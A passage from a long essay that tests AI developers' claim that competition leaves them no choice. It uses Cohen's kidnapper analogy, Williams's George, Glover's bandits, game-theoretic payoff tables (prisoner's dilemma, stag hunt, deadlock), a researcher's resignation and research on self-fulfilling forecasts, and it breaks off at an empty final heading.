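The company might have a good answer, and Cohen's treatment of the rich helps show what it would be. Suppose developers oppose a law requiring outside audits, saying that if it passed they would move their research abroad and local people would lose their jobs. They may be bluffing, in which case their claim that they would move is false. They may mean it even though they could pay for the audits and remain enormously profitable. Cohen called the equivalent position among the rich the standard case, and thought the rich had no adequate answer in that case. Or the audits might ruin the developers. Cohen accepted that people who would bear a special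 burden, such as overworked surgeons, could justify asking for more, and a company facing ruin could give its neighbours a similar reason.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler pressed Cohen on whether people may, within reason, look after their own interests even when others lose by it. Cohen agreed that they may, but doubted that such a modest right could justify great wealth alongside great poverty. That right would be even harder to extend to a company that thinks its work might kill everyone.

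### Where the comparison with kidnapping fails

Unlike the kidnapper, who can free the child by himself, no developer can end the race alone. It can influence what its rivals do but not control it. Cohen's test therefore gives listeners no reason to dismiss the part of a developer's claim that predicts its rivals' conduct. They should judge that part on the evidence, as they would if anyone else had made it.

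Cohen faced a similar problem, since no single rich person makes it true that the rich will work less. He answered with the example of a large band of kidnappers. A member who tells the parents that "giving us the money is the only way" to get their child back can't excuse himself by saying the band could manage without him. The member may bear less responsibility than a lone kidnapper, but he can't say he had no part in the result.

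A frontier developer resembles this member in some ways, but the band has a common plan, while developers may sincerely wish that they would all stop. Leaving the band also does the child no harm, whereas a careful developer that leaves the race may put everyone in more danger if a careless rival takes the lead. A kidnapper who knew that a crueller guard would replace him might have a reason to stay, but he would also have a strong reason to help the child escape, and his staying would look much worse if he never tried.

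The test also leaves open who owes explanations to whom. Cohen recalled that British ministers in the 1960s treated Swiss bankers as an outside force whose reactions they had to predict, and didn't expect the bankers to justify themselves to Britain. American officials often see Chinese developers the same way. It is harder for them to see American developers that way, because those companies are subject to American law and ask the American public to trust them.

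### "If we don't build it, others will"

Developers also use a simpler argument, which Bernard Williams made famous in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist. *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas* reproduces the passage. George has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to someone likely to pursue the research "with greater zeal".

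Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts only by their results, would have to say that George should obviously accept. He doubted that accepting was right, let alone obviously right. He held that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that a theory leaves out George's integrity if it asks him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

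The colleague argues that the weapons research will happen anyway, and that it will go more slowly with George than with his replacement because George will do it reluctantly. Developers often treat these two claims as one. A careful frontier developer can't claim to slow the work, because it has to move about as fast as its rivals to influence the field from the front. Its case therefore depends on being more careful at the same speed.

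Jonathan Glover discussed the same sort of scientist in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, so he could not simply reply that weapons research is wrong in itself. He accepted that the scientist's excuse is sometimes sound, but thought people use it far too freely.

One common mistake is to treat a very small contribution as no contribution. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's dinner. A week later, feeling guilty, they return and find 100 beans in every bowl. This time each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that where many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has done a share of that harm, which in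 this case is one dinner per bandit.

He contrasted this with an election, where a vote makes no difference to the result unless it changes the winner. AI development resembles both cases in some ways. Each developer that hires researchers, buys chips and publishes methods may speed up the whole field a little, much as each bandit takes a few more beans. A particular discovery may be more like an election, because once one company has made it and others have copied it, it hardly matters who else was about to make it.

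It also matters whether someone is filling a vacancy. George's laboratory has one post, so if he refuses it, another chemist takes it. A company that starts training frontier models usually adds a competitor rather than taking a place another company would have filled, and the others may speed up in response.

Refusing can have other effects even when a replacement is certain. Glover pointed out that a scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, and can campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. Colleagues may think less of the work because someone they respect turned it down. These effects may be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, but they could be large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. A leading developer is much closer to Russell's position than to George's.

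"Others will build it" is a good reason when they would build the same thing at about the same time and with the same care, and when refusing would influence nobody. It leaves out the speaker's own contribution when their work speeds up the whole field, or when they are prominent enough for others to follow.

### Four developers

Suppose that four developers are trying to build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and that safety researchers need 36 months to learn how to control it. These numbers, all invented, show how soon one of the developers will finish:

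| Developers still working | Time until the first system | Compared with the 36 months needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 24 months | 12 months too soon |
| Three | 27 months | 9 months too soon |
| Two | 33 months | 3 months too soon |
| One | 48 months | 12 months to spare |
| None | Nobody builds it | No deadline |

Each of the four says, "If we alone stopped, three others would continue, and the system would still arrive too soon." All four are right, because stopping alone would delay the system by only three months.

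But each developer's three "others" include companies that are saying the same thing about it. Together, the four statements describe only what the four developers are doing. If all four concluded that the race can't be stopped, they would be wrong, because any three of them could stop it from ending too soon.

Adding up what each could do alone would also mislead them. Three developers that each gain three months by stopping alone would seem to gain nine in total, but if they stop together they gain 24. The third to stop adds 15 months, five times as much as the first, although it does the same thing. The time a developer can gain by stopping therefore depends on who else stops, and a forecast that holds the others fixed will miss most of it.

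The four statements also leave out what each company would do if the others were willing to stop. Perhaps each continues only because it expects the rest to, and all four would readily sign an agreement to stop. Or perhaps one of them would continue even if the others stopped. The statements are true either way, so anyone who wants to know has to ask each company whether it would stop if two of the others did.

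What is fixed also depends on who is planning. The developer's own strategists should compare 24 months with 27. A government with authority over all four could consider every row of the table. One with authority over only two can gain nine months by itself and needs another government for the rest.

### What one of the four owes

David Estlund's argument about Bill and his rubbish suggested that the developers as a group have a duty to slow down even if they are unwilling. An individual developer still has to decide what to do while the others continue at the same pace.

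Sometimes the planner should stop competing. Stopping would gain three months, which are worth having, so the planner should stay in the race only if it can show that its presence makes the race safer by enough to outweigh that gain.

If stopping alone really would raise the danger, the company should offer its competitors a joint stop. It could promise to stop as soon as two of them make the same promise. All three promises would then take effect together, so no company would have to stop first. The Paris Agreement on climate change had a similar condition and took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined.

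Whoever makes such an offer gives up little until others accept it, so it is easy to make insincerely. The offer should therefore specify what work would stop, for how long, and how the others could check. It should also be a promise, unlike Anthropic's "We expect that we would" in *When AI Builds Itself*.

Offers may fail because competition law blocks them, one company refuses, or a fifth is about to enter. The company that made them should then put some effort into supporting rules that would bind all of them, and at the very least should not lobby against such rules. It can do this while continuing to compete, so its rivals' conduct doesn't excuse a failure to do so.

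### Howard's proposal

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, proposed what he called an easy way to slow down AI that improves itself. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no company would gain too much power over the rest. He complained that Anthropic had done the opposite, using its best model for its own frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same.

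Howard wants to open AI to as many people as possible and doesn't want to slow it down. He meant that if a company has the best model and says the world should slow down, it should start with its own use of that model. This applies the second check fairly, because a company can restrict what its own researchers do without anyone's permission.

The challenge is also harder to dismiss as self-serving than a call for a general pause. A pause might preserve the leader's position, and the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) remarked that it is convenient for a company if its competitors pause while billions of dollars keep coming in. The leader would probably lose its position under Howard's rule.

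The best reply is that the rule would not stop the frontier from advancing. If the second-ranked company can use the leader's model for research, it may soon build something better. The rule would then apply to that company, and a third could use the new model to overtake it, so the lead would change hands more often. If the other companies never agreed to the rule, whichever one took the lead next could use its own model as it liked. Staff at a company bound by the rule could also keep improving AI with older tools.

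So Anthropic could reject the proposal without being inconsistent, but this reply doesn't justify its current use of Claude. The company could still limit the research it gives Claude on its own, or offer to do so if OpenAI and Google accepted the same limit. It could also publish how much Claude speeds up its research, so that outsiders could judge what a limit would achieve. The argument that rivals use their models too applies only to the unilateral limit, so Anthropic would need other reasons to reject the other two options.

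### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, faced George's choice while already working inside the laboratory. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). At Anthropic he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that he left because he was concerned about AI that improves itself.

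The obvious reply to Coxon is that Anthropic can hire someone else who will probably worry less. If many people follow him, the company may become less careful. Suppose that 30 members of a team of 100 are seriously worried about the technology. If 20 of them resign and only one in ten of their replacements is worried, the team will have 12 worried members left and will work about as fast as before. Glover had a related objection to people who refuse to take part in something bad only so that they won't be the ones doing it. He argued that others may suffer as a result of their refusal.

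This reply is strongest for people whose work makes the models safer. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon but stayed. Axios reported that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If Hubinger left, the company might lose some of the work most likely to produce a plan. Coxon's work on pretraining helped make models more capable. If his replacement is slower or takes months to find, that delay is part of what he wanted, so he and Hubinger could both have made the right choice.

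Coxon's resignation also had the kind of side effects that Glover described. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This made his warning more credible than one from an employee with shares to protect. His post had more than 115 million views by the following day, but that doesn't show that anyone changed course. Anthropic released its next leading models two months later.

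The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work. A company can fill one vacancy far more easily than a hundred at once, so an employee who says "they would only replace me" is in the same position as each of the four developers. Employees could make conditional offers too, such as a pledge to stop work on self-improving systems once a stated number of colleagues, preferably at more than one company, had signed it. Nobody would have to give up a job just to make a gesture, and executives who say that competition leaves them no choice would have to account for the pledge in their plans.

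## Do the payoffs support the claim that no one can stop?

Executives who say that competition leaves them no choice are claiming that, whatever their rivals do, they would lose more by stopping than by carrying on. People often make this claim by calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Axios used the phrase in a July headline about the developers, and it appears in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The third check is to write down those payoffs and see whether they make stopping as hopeless as the phrase suggests.

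### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026, illustrates this with two countries, A and B, deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that alone has the weapons can take 2 from the other. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

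| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B doesn't build, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. A therefore builds in either case, B reasons the same way, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. Promises alone won't help, because each country gains 1 by breaking its promise. The countries would need a penalty larger than 1 for building.

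In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to do so. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The post's example is two countries that already have nuclear weapons and must decide whether to fire them. Either could retaliate after an attack, but with fewer weapons.

| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
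| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B holds fire, A prefers to hold fire too, because striking would bring retaliation. If B is going to strike, A does slightly better by striking as well. Neither country needs a penalty to keep it from attacking a peaceful rival, but each needs to be confident that the rival is peaceful.

A strategist who sees AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma will think a slowdown is impossible unless someone can punish cheating, and nobody has the authority to punish both the United States and China. If the strategist sees it as a stag hunt instead, they will look for ways to show each government that the other has stopped, which is still difficult but is a problem engineers and diplomats can work on.

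### When building alone stops paying

The August post models the AI race with two sides that are equally careful and equally likely to win. The winner gets W and the loser gets −W. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI, causing a catastrophe that subtracts D from each side's payoff. If neither side builds, both get 0.

A side that builds alone is sure to win, so it expects

(1 − q)W − qD.

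This is less than 0, the payoff if neither builds, when

q > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post was a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence between rival AI builders fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A threshold of 50% would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

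If the rival is going to build, a side that stays out loses unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − q)W − qD. If it builds too, it is as likely to win as to lose, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and leave −qD. The risk of catastrophe is q either way, because only the winner's AI matters in this model. Building therefore adds no danger and gives the side an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so each side prefers to build if the other does.

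With W at 100 and D at 900, one side's payoffs are:

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 50 | −100 |
| Both build | −45 | −180 |
| Only the rival builds | −140 | −260 |

At 5%, building alone beats mutual restraint, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, they are in a stag hunt, because a side would lose 100 by building if its rival had stopped.

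Crossing the threshold doesn't immediately make stopping easy. At 20%, a side that stops saves 100 if its rival stops too, but loses an extra 80 if its rival builds. It should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 80/180, or 44%, likely to stop. In general, it needs to think that chance is at least (1 − q)W/qD. In the table, "never" marks the cases where even certainty that the rival will stop would not be enough, which are the prisoner's dilemmas.

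| Catastrophe compared with winning | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good | Never | Never | Never | 100% |
| 9 times as bad | Never | 100% | 44% | 11% |
| 99 times as bad | 19% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more. The post concludes that, given such leaders' own views, cooperation with China should be possible. But at a 10% risk, a leader who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good would have to be certain that China would stop before choosing to stop too. A leader who thinks it is 99 times as bad would need only 9% confidence. Two leaders who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to stop.

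Outsiders can also use the threshold to test what leaders say. An executive who puts the risk at 10% and calls the race a prisoner's dilemma is implying that catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as winning is good. That is a strange belief about human extinction, and the executive should have to defend it.

Some leaders might privately believe something close to it. A commenter on the post pointed out that for a leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that few government officials think this way, but that heads of AI companies might. A leader who thinks this way will value winning far more than a citizen who prefers a slower, safer route to the same life-extending medicine.

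### Carlsmith's two countries

Carlsmith reaches a stag hunt from different assumptions: one country is more careful than its rival, and going slower delays superintelligence instead of preventing it. The chance of extinction is 50% if only the more careful country rushes, 60% if only its rival does, and 10% if neither does. If neither rushes, the world that follows is somewhere between the ones each country would have created.

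If the rival is going to rush, the careful country has good reason to get there first, because that lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a world it prefers. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the better world a country might win by rushing could easily not be worth that added risk.

Whether it is worth it depends on how bad the rival's world would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to the careful country, a world it leads is worth 100, a world its rival leads is worth v, and the world after mutual restraint is halfway between those two. Rushing alone is then worth 50, and mutual restraint is worth

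0.9 × (100 + v)/2 = 45 + 0.45v.

Restraint is better if v is more than about 11. An American official who thinks a world led by Beijing would be only slightly better than extinction is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though rushing alone makes extinction five times as likely.

The August post claims that the cost of losing never affects its threshold. That is true in its model, where a pause means nobody ever builds superintelligence. But if a pause only delays superintelligence, someone may still lead the world that follows. Strategists who especially fear that China would lead can therefore find restraint less attractive without misunderstanding the game theory.

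### Racing without a reason to race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of AI Impacts compares AI competition to rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities haul them in is not enough reason for a city to want the biggest one.

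Grace argues that going fast may not benefit even the racer. People cite the supposed race as a reason to impose very heavy burdens on others, and as a reason to give up on coordination because they assume rivals can't be dissuaded. Both arguments hold only if racing is in the racers' interest.

In the August model, a side whose rival is building still gains by joining in. But this assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. Competition could add danger if it made both sides hurry, or if the loser's AI could also escape control. With the payoffs above, if this raised the risk from 20% to more than about 29%, each side would do better to stay out even while the other built. Carlsmith also allows for this case, in which going slower is the only rational choice for both.

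Seeing two companies race therefore doesn't reveal which game they are in, because they would race in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt where neither trusted the other, and in a game they had both misunderstood. A model can obscure this uncertainty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of disaster. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule. To produce the 18-month result, Gan adjusted how strongly speed improves a developer's chance of the prize until the developers chose to spend half their computing power on research. This is a sensible way to estimate how large the reward for speed would have to be, but it can't be evidence that the reward is that large, because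 Gan assumed that the developers respond to it correctly.

### Rivals who would rather race

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety policy, also rejects the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, but for the opposite reason. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said too many people building AI don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. He expected that if Anthropic dropped out, they would say "This is awesome!" and recruit more easily. He compared the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers, where fighting back isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

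Game theorists call this kind of game a deadlock. Each side prefers a race to a joint stop, so neither would gain from an agreement to stop, even a perfectly enforced one. In the August model, this happens when the risk is very low and the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing.

People can also see a deadlock because they aren't looking far enough ahead. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 points each in a round, and two who both develop safely get 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Always developing unsafely therefore has the lower expected score once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. An executive who looks only at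 the next release could sincerely report that nobody wants to slow down.

Karnofsky returned to the argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), writing that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". But this would also be true in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. To show that the companies are in a deadlock, he would need evidence that they would reject a pause even if it bound everyone.

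Some public evidence points the other way. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei said he would prefer that as well. In July, senior staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed the statement asking for tools to slow development. Such statements are easy to make, and Karnofsky's argument requires only one or two capable companies to disagree with them. But he declined to name any, so nobody can ask those companies what they would do.

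If he is right, a voluntary pause will fail, but a law might work, because a government can stop a company under its authority whether or not the company wants to stop. Karnofsky accepts this, and said in the interview that the only way to be really safe would be for everyone to have to follow the same rules. His objection therefore gives Anthropic a reason to support such rules as well as not to pause alone.

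### Leaders and laggards

All the calculations so far assume the two sides are equally likely to win if both race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where they asked whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a country's own interests. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses removes that risk from its own AI but is less likely to win.

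They found four possible situations, depending on how costly a catastrophe would be:

- Both countries race.
- Each will pause if the other does, which is a stag hunt.
- Both pause.
- The country in front pauses, while the one behind races to overtake it.

Their formulas give two thresholds for a contest between two countries that are level, where the winner gains everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced.

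Suppose one country would win nine times out of ten if both raced. It will pause, whatever its rival does, if a catastrophe would be at least about as bad as a safe win would be good. Its rival will keep racing unless a catastrophe would be at least about 3.7 times as bad as that, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. So if an American strategist finds that the United States would gain by pausing, that doesn't show that China would too.

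Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates, but that a moratorium may be closer to countries' self-interest than people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. Their evidence includes open letters, American opinion polls and the new government AI safety institutes. Little of it concerns the people who would decide for China. They acknowledge that their model treats the harm from a catastrophe as a fact both countries know, when each would really act on its own beliefs about it.

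### Denial, extra rivals and inspection

Differences in belief can turn a stag hunt into a race. Suppose the real risk is 20%, but one government thinks it is 1%. With W at 100 and D at 900, that government expects to gain 90 by building alone, so it will build whatever its rival does. Its better-informed rival then does best by building too. Inspectors can't solve this, because neither side is mistaken about what the other is doing. The first government needs convincing evidence of the danger. Carlsmith adds that an actor who thinks the risk isn't real may not want a joint slowdown, so its situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

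More rivals also make restraint harder. At a risk of 20%, a developer with one rival should stop if it thinks that rival is at least 44% likely to stop. With three rivals who decide independently and would be equally likely to win, it should stop only if it thinks each is at least about 75% likely to stop, since any one of them could cause the catastrophe alone. In Gan's model, adding developers makes each one race harder, and if one slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way to that pace. Gan expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each still gains as much as before by going faster.

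Inspection also changes the payoffs, though not always for the better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Only racing can last when the danger is low, only restraint can last when it is high, and either is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a bigger lead before its rival notices.

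*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, adds the possibility that a rival will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, they always race until disaster strikes. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, since its rival can see this and follow. But it also means each firm loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop. At middling levels of trust, a modest improvement in inspection can therefore ruin a plan to stop on the same day. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by a co-author of *When AI Builds Itself*, took the paper as an argument for both openness and tools to verify what companies report. The paper also supports settling who stops first before inspections begin.

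### What a planner should write down

A planner who says that the payoffs rule out stopping should list each side's payoffs and say where each came from. Very few will come from observation. Planners can see that companies race when nobody has stopped, but not what any company would do if all the others had stopped.

Most of the other entries will be assumptions, including the risk of catastrophe, how bad it would be compared with losing, whether a second racer adds danger, and what happens after a pause. Gan sets a good example by labelling each input as assumed, fitted or borrowed. The 75% chance of catastrophe in the main case comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan repeats the analysis at 25%, the share of racing's extra danger attributed to the contest for the prize falls from 65% to 44%. If a planner's conclusion changes when one assumption moves within a reasonable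 range, the planner should say that the payoffs don't settle the matter.

The planner also has to say whose beliefs the numbers represent. An American planner needs to know what Chinese leaders think the risk is, even if they are wrong, to predict what China will do, but needs the best available estimate of the real risk to decide what the United States should do. A planner who believes the risk is 20% and thinks Beijing puts it at 1% should use 1% for the prediction and 20% for the decision.

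The list should also specify whose losses are included. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. A company could calculate its own payoffs the same way, and its claim that "we can't afford to stop" would then account for its shareholders' losses but not for other people's lives.

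## Can assuming competition help to bring it about?

A government that would stop if its rival stopped has less reason to stop after hearing that the rival never will. If it carries on, the rival also has less reason to stop, and the forecast comes true partly because people believed it. The fourth check is whether a planner's assumption of competition could help cause competition in this way.

### Bank runs and option prices

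In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton named the effect in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932. One morning more depositors than usual come in, a rumour spreads that the bank is failing, and people queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails, and the depositors who ran can cite its failure as proof that they were right.

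Merton's other examples included two governments that arm because each expects war, as in the security dilemma. His definition is strict because it requires the belief to be false at first. But a forecast can also be partly true and become truer when people act on it, as when a mild rivalry turns into a fierce one. Critics of AI strategy usually need to show only this weaker effect.

In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist of finance Donald MacKenzie also distinguished using a theory without changing what it describes from using it in a way that makes the world more like the theory. His main case was the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the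 formula. They bought options that looked cheap by comparison and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed prices towards the formula's. After the stock market crash of 1987, the formula fitted prices less well again.

MacKenzie also allowed for theories that become less accurate when people use them. A forecast of an AI race could become less accurate in this way if it frightened governments into preventing the race, so publishing a bleak forecast is not a fault in itself.

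### When a forecast can tip the result

Carlsmith warns that predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling. Whether they are depends partly on the payoffs. In the August model, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the two sides are in a stag hunt. Each should then stop if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to stop.

If each puts that chance at 50%, both stop and each gets 0. If both instead believe a respected forecast that puts it at 40%, both build and each gets −180, and the forecast's only apparent mistake is that it was too hopeful.

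At a 5% risk, the same forecast would change nothing, because each side would build regardless of what it expected the other to do. Critics who say that talk of a race creates the race are therefore assuming something closer to a stag hunt. Strategists who call the situation a prisoner's dilemma can reply that their forecasts don't cause this harm, but they then have to defend the payoffs they assume.

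Governments' expectations of each other are only one of the routes by which an assumption of rivalry could act.

| Route | How the assumption acts | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' expectations | A government hears that its rival will never stop, so it gives up on stopping too. | Its plans change after the statement, and no new model or export control explains the change. |
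| Law and funding | Legislators reject a safety rule, or pay for faster development, because they think rivals won't hold back. | Legislators who cite the race had supported similar rules before. |
| Recruitment | People who want to win a race join a company, and people who want to end it leave. | The views of the staff shift as people come and go. |
| Alternatives nobody studies | Nobody develops inspection methods for an agreement that everyone thinks is impossible. | Funders turn down such work because they expect no agreement. |

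The last route is the hardest to notice. If nobody develops the inspection methods, an agreement will be impossible to verify, and the people who called it impossible will seem to have been right.

### The same game under two names

Psychologists and economists have tested the first route by changing a game's name. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game", but the rules and payoffs were the same. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews such studies, lists this one as having 48 players, who each played seven rounds with the same partner. It reports that cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the "Community" name.

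People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. They also expected the game's name to matter much less than it did. Strategists who predict rivals' actions from their impressions of those rivals could make the same mistake.

The name might have changed how much players cared about their partners, or only what they expected their partners to do. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these explanations with 448 people who each played a single round. When both players chose at the same time, cooperation was 18.5 points higher under the "Community" name than under a stock market name. When one player chose first and the other saw the choice before responding, the name had no detectable effect. The second player no longer had to guess what the first would do, so the name should still have affected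 the second player's choice if it made people care more about their partners. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names change players' beliefs rather than their preferences.

If this carries over to governments, a strategist who calls AI a race may change what an official expects Beijing to do without changing the official's goals. Seeing a rival actually stop could be a remedy, since the official would then rely less on the strategist's description.

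But the effect isn't reliable. The 2023 review found several studies with no significant difference, including those that compared a suggestive name with a neutral one. In a few others, people cooperated slightly less under the "Community" name. In the review's own experiment, 188 people in Zurich decided how much to give to a shared fund. They gave more under "Community" than under "Wall Street" over ten rounds, but not when the game consisted of only one decision.

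*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that people gave more under the "Wall Street" name in a game where some players moved before others. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for players' beliefs. The two names may therefore create different expectations in different settings. A critic who objects to the word "race" should find out what people expect when they hear it, because the word alone doesn't determine that.

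### Economics students and recruits to a race

In 2005, the management scholars Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton argued that economic theories can become true because people design institutions around them, adopt them as norms and describe the world in the theories' terms. For example, a manager who assumes employees will shirk may watch them constantly, and employees who feel distrusted may then do only what the manager can see.

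If that is right, people who study economics might become more selfish. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Students met in groups of three, talked, and then chose privately how to play against each of the other two. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. After Frank and colleagues allowed for sex, year of study and the conditions of the game, the gap was still about 17 percentage points.

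Selfish students may simply be more likely to choose economics, and Frank and colleagues acknowledged that these figures couldn't rule this out. They therefore also asked students at the start and end of a semester whether they would, for example, return a lost envelope containing $100. Students' answers became less honest more often in a standard economics class than in an astronomy class.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, repeated the survey in four classes and found no change that was significant at the 5% level. They also left stamped, unsealed envelopes containing $10 in 64 classrooms, as if someone had dropped them. Students returned 18 of the 32 left in economics classes (56%) and 10 of the 32 left in other classes (31%). That difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it doesn't suggest that economics students are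 less honest when real money is at stake.

Yezer and colleagues made another point that supports the strategists. If a course lowers students' estimate of how many people would return lost money from 80% to 30%, whether it has harmed them depends partly on the true figure. Likewise, an official who learns to expect less cooperation from Beijing may be correcting a mistake.

Self-selection would still be a problem for a company that recruits people to win a race. Even if studying economics makes nobody more selfish, a department that attracts selfish students will have more of them. A developer that presents its work as a contest with China may similarly lose people like Coxon and attract people who want to win. Its executives could then truthfully report that the staff would never accept a pause, without mentioning that the company's framing had helped select those staff.

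Frank and colleagues also found that talking reduced defection. When students could promise to cooperate, the defection rates were 28.6% for economics majors and 25.9% for others, although nobody could enforce the promises. Governments have far more at stake than a dollar or two, so this is weak evidence about treaties. But it is a reason not to assume that people who defect without talking would also defect after talking.

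### Do events correct false theories?

Felin and Foss replied to Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton in 2009 that reality limits which theories can be self-fulfilling, and that events tend to correct false ones. In one clear case, Soviet officials imposed Trofim Lysenko's mistaken biology on farms for years, but crops did not come to behave as he predicted, because plants have no expectations that a theory could change.

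However, events can correct a theory only if somebody acts in a way that would expose its errors. The depositors in Merton's parable never learned that their bank had been sound, because their withdrawals forced it to close. If an American government is so sure China would refuse a pause that it never proposes one, it won't learn whether China would have agreed.

Felin and Foss's argument works best where competitors act on different theories. A trader who thinks others have mispriced an option can bet against them and profit if right. A developer that thinks its rivals would follow a pause can test this by pausing, but if it is wrong, it may fall behind and be unable to try again. False beliefs about rivals can therefore survive longer than false beliefs about prices.

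### An experiment with an AI race

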